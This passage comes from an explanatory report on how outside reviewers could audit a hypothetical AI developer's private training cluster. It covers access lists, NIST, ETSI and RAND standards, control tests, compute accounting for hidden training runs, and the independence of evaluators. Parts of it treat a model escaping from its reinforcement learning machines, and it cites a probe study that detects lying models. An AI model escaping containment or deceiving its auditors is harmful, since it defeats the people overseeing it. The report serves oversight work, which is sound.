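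Employees are another source of information. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at AAL-4, rewards for people who report unaccounted-for computing power. They also suggest checking randomly chosen logs and comparing a company's publications with its internal documents.

### Inspecting the controls against a standard

With the list, the reviewer can check whether each account that can read the weights belongs to someone who needs that access, and can read the network settings of the reinforcement learning machines. Larkspur could remove unneeded accounts the day before the review and export a clean list, so the reviewer should watch an engineer run the search and ask for the same list from an old backup.

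A reviewer also needs criteria besides Larkspur's own policy for judging the controls. According to Brundage and colleagues, no detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is universally accepted. Three documents could fill part of the gap.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), draft guidance SP 800-239 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. It recommends that operators log user requests and the model's responses, check every user and device continuously, and require human approval before critical actions such as deploying a new model. It also counts autonomous AI agents as possible insiders, which makes it more relevant to containment than most security guidance.

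NIST published the draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The guidance is voluntary and offers possible solutions rather than requirements that a cluster can pass or fail, but Mondaq expects government purchasing rules and commercial contracts to incorporate the finished version. For more specific controls, NIST plans to draw on its work on scientific supercomputers, including *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026).

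The draft leaves out the site's perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, and the vetting of staff and suppliers. A related NIST project will cover these. A reviewer who relied only on the draft would check access rights, networks and logs, but could miss a dishonest technician or an unlocked door.

The European standards body ETSI has gone further towards firm requirements. Its technical specification TS 104 033, *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (May 2026), uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires a platform to block remote logins with full administrator rights, check its own software at startup, record events involving models and datasets, and prevent unauthorised access to those records.

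But the specification only recommends making logs impossible to change once the platform has recorded them. This is a serious weakness for an outside reviewer, because a log the developer can edit is poor evidence of what the developer did. ETSI wrote the specification for platform designers, so it describes features to build but not how an auditor should sample or test them. Its isolation rules mainly separate customers who share a machine, which matters little in Larkspur's own data centre.

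RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at the lowest to most top-priority operations by the most capable states at the highest. It also suggests preliminary measures for each level. With these levels, a reviewer can ask the much clearer question of which attackers Larkspur could probably withstand. The levels are a research organisation's proposal and have no legal force of their own. They cover only theft, so a cluster could reach a high level and still let a model escape.

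A reviewer would probably have to combine all three. RAND's levels can set the goal for protecting weights, ETSI's requirements can test the platform, and NIST's draft can help the reviewer look for threats the other two don't cover. The reviewer would still need to write separate tests for containment. The choice of standard shouldn't be left to Larkspur, which could narrow the review's findings by insisting on whichever one it already meets.

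### Testing the controls

Documents show only how a control should work, so the reviewer also has to test it. At Larkspur, the reviewer could try to copy a checkpoint using an ordinary engineer's account, or run a harmless program on a reinforcement learning machine to try to contact an outside address through every available service. The reviewer could also set off an alert at three in the morning and time the response.

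Larkspur controls the date, the amount of warning and often the machines. Stopping the chips is expensive, so it has good reason to be careful and might offer a separate copy of the environment for testing instead. This is a reasonable compromise only if the reviewer confirms that the copy has the same settings as the live cluster, and checks again later. Brundage and colleagues also want test facilities that prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests, so that it can't prepare for the next round.

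In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to determine by experiment how much access such tests need. They studied audits of models, but the results have some bearing on audits of clusters too.

The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's level of access to a model, the number of the model's answers it received, and the size of the probe. The lowest level of access provided only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the raw scores behind the answer and then the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points and looked for cases where more of one resource could make up for less of another.

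One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small models that the researchers had trained. Getting more answers helped most, cutting the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with reasonably large probes, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the difference in treatment is visible in the answers themselves.

In another task, the probe had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a question or cheated by substituting its response to a different one. The researchers scored this on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With access to only the final answers, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many answers it was given. Access to both the raw score and the hidden layers raised its result by about 0.19 on average.

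The last task, run on four large language models, was to detect whether a reply was a lie. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. But these scores were for the type of lie the probe had trained on. With the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other types of lie.

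The cheating task is the closest to a security review, since Larkspur could also hand over records from the wrong machine or the wrong week. In that experiment, extra examples of the same shallow evidence did not help, which suggests a reviewer should be wary if Larkspur offers a thousand summary reports in place of a few original logs. This is only an analogy, because the models in the task were tiny, with five inputs each, and nobody in the study inspected a log or a network.

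The researchers also knew the right answers and could train their probes on them, which a real auditor usually can't do. They present the method as a template that others could extend to internal documents and logs. Their results are a good argument against a single access rule for every kind of audit, but they don't yet establish how much access a cluster review needs.

### Accounting for computing power

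None of the tests so far would reveal a training run that Larkspur hadn't declared. To find one, the reviewer needs compute accounting, which means tracking a company's use of computing power in order to confirm declared runs and look for undeclared ones. In the basic calculation, the reviewer multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period, subtracts the chip-hours the company has declared, and sees what is left.

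Suppose the reviewer examines 180 days at Larkspur's data centre. Pretraining took about 208 million chip-hours at the chip speed assumed in the earlier examples.

| Item | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Available: 100,000 chips × 24 hours × 180 days | 432 |
| Declared pretraining run | 208 |
| Declared experiments and inference (running finished models) | 130 |
| Maintenance and breakdowns, at 5% | 22 |
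| Unexplained remainder | 72 |

With these chips, 72 million chip-hours would be enough for another training run of just over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Larkspur could therefore have trained a second model above the threshold used in several American rules without telling anyone.

The missing hours could also have an ordinary explanation. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run. If breakdowns took 10% of the time instead of 5%, they would explain 22 million of the missing hours. Chips also sit idle between jobs while engineers fix software or wait for data. A remainder this large justifies asking questions, but it is not evidence of a hidden run.

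The sum can also fail to reveal a secret run. Larkspur could label the run as inference, which would make the remainder disappear. Or, if it gave only the total FLOP for the declared run, it could understate its chips' efficiency. At 35% utilisation instead of 40%, the declared run would seem to need 238 million chip-hours, which would account for another 30 million.

Storage and network records could help a reviewer detect the false label. According to Guo and Tomlinson, training reads data in large batches, saves checkpoints frequently and produces bursts of traffic between chips, whereas inference produces many small reads. A job labelled "inference" that saved a huge checkpoint every hour would look suspicious. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because the model generates answers and updates its weights in the same run.

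Electricity use could show whether the chips were really idle. If a busy chip draws 700 watts and an idle one 100, then 72 million busy chip-hours use about 43 gigawatt-hours more than the same number of idle ones. That would raise the chips' total consumption over the six months by about 18%, which should be visible on an electricity bill. The bill is valuable because it is one of the few records of a private cluster that another company keeps. A developer that generates its own power may not have one, though it would have fuel bills. Cooling complicates the calculation, and a reviewer can't tell from a power reading whether a busy chip was training a model or running one.

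More detailed readings are available inside the cluster, where each server has a small controller that records its temperature and power use. ETSI recommends that platforms monitor the power of AI chips in real time to catch faults, and a reviewer could use the same readings to see which machines were busy and when. But a company determined to hide a run might alter them. Larkspur's administrators run the controllers, and Guo and Tomlinson describe security flaws that could let somebody take them over.

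The two highest assurance levels depend on records that are hard to fake. At AAL-3, the company would keep logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin, and software would continuously monitor for undeclared training. AAL-4 would add hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to provide evidence of its own state. Inspectors would also take some chips apart to check for tampering. Until these methods are ready, compute accounting is much better at detecting carelessness than deliberate deception.

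The records need to be more accurate when the threshold is lower. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 16% of the cluster's capacity over the 180 days, so reasonably good records could rule one out. A run at the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take only 1.6%, which is less than the allowance for breakdowns. The sum also leaves out chips in any building that Larkspur never listed, so the reviewer has to rely on the earlier check of purchases against the inventory to detect those.

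### Deciding what the report contains

Brundage and colleagues think an audit report should state what the auditor examined, what the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. If Larkspur refused access to something, that belongs in the report. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version, and the public would get a summary or a redacted copy.

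Larkspur should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, since a wrong claim about its security could do real damage. Brundage and colleagues would put those corrections on record, so readers could see what the company objected to and how the auditor responded. However, a company could easily use this process to soften the draft as well.

In October 2026, the largest developers and their evaluators were arguing about how much control developers should have over what evaluators publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and were still seeking strict control on 5 October.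 One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but with new firms it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it made major redactions.

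Anthropic's exception for new firms could be important because it might cover the company's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it could approve Faculty's first reports. A company may understandably want to build trust with an evaluator before letting it work without restrictions, but readers can't build the same trust if they see only approved reports.

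OpenAI's approach is better because a reader at least learns that something is missing, but OpenAI still decides what counts as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge risk. At Larkspur, the design of the reinforcement learning machines might be both a trade secret and the reason a model could escape from them. Existing contracts don't resolve this in the evaluator's favour. One that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

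More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking that evaluators have, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Protecting secrets during a review

Developers are right to worry about leaks, and that risk is the best argument for exempting private clusters. Other industries have ways to limit it. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" studies the other firm's confidential information and stays out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. Reviewers can work on the developer's premises with monitored devices, and an audit firm can divide the work so that no single reviewer sees everything.

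Software may eventually help reviewers too. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected areas of Nvidia chips to run evaluations without exposing either side's secrets. So far this has worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Some protections would weaken the review. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed having developers' employees watch embedded teams as they work. An escort keeps reviewers out of off-limits rooms, but an employee who sits in on every interview may discourage colleagues from speaking openly. Watching the teams also conflicts with the recommendation that companies shouldn't observe the tests. Larkspur could instead have its staff check what reviewers take out of the building, without watching them work.

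Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This seems sensible if it applies to individuals, since a firm could send different people to each company, but applying it to whole firms could make a firm depend on a single client for most of its income. Financial auditing rules usually treat getting 10% or 15% of a firm's fees from one client as a threat to independence, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors could stay below that with so few frontier developers to serve.

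### When the developer picks and pays

California's new rules for auditors forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope for repeat business. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. They want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company, and staff to wait before moving between the auditor and the company. At AAL-3 and above, somebody other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

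Outside reviewers can depend on a company for access as well as money. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but ended up spending six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation for each extension, and without it they would have had less complete records.

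The two groups praised the access they eventually received and stood by their findings. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A reviewer can therefore feel pressure even when the company makes no threat.

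If state officials assigned reviewers, as an agency in California has suggested, and paid them with fees collected from all large developers, reviewers would feel much less of that pressure. Larkspur would still control the doors and the logs, so the reviewer would also need a legal right of access and a regulator to call if Larkspur denied that access.
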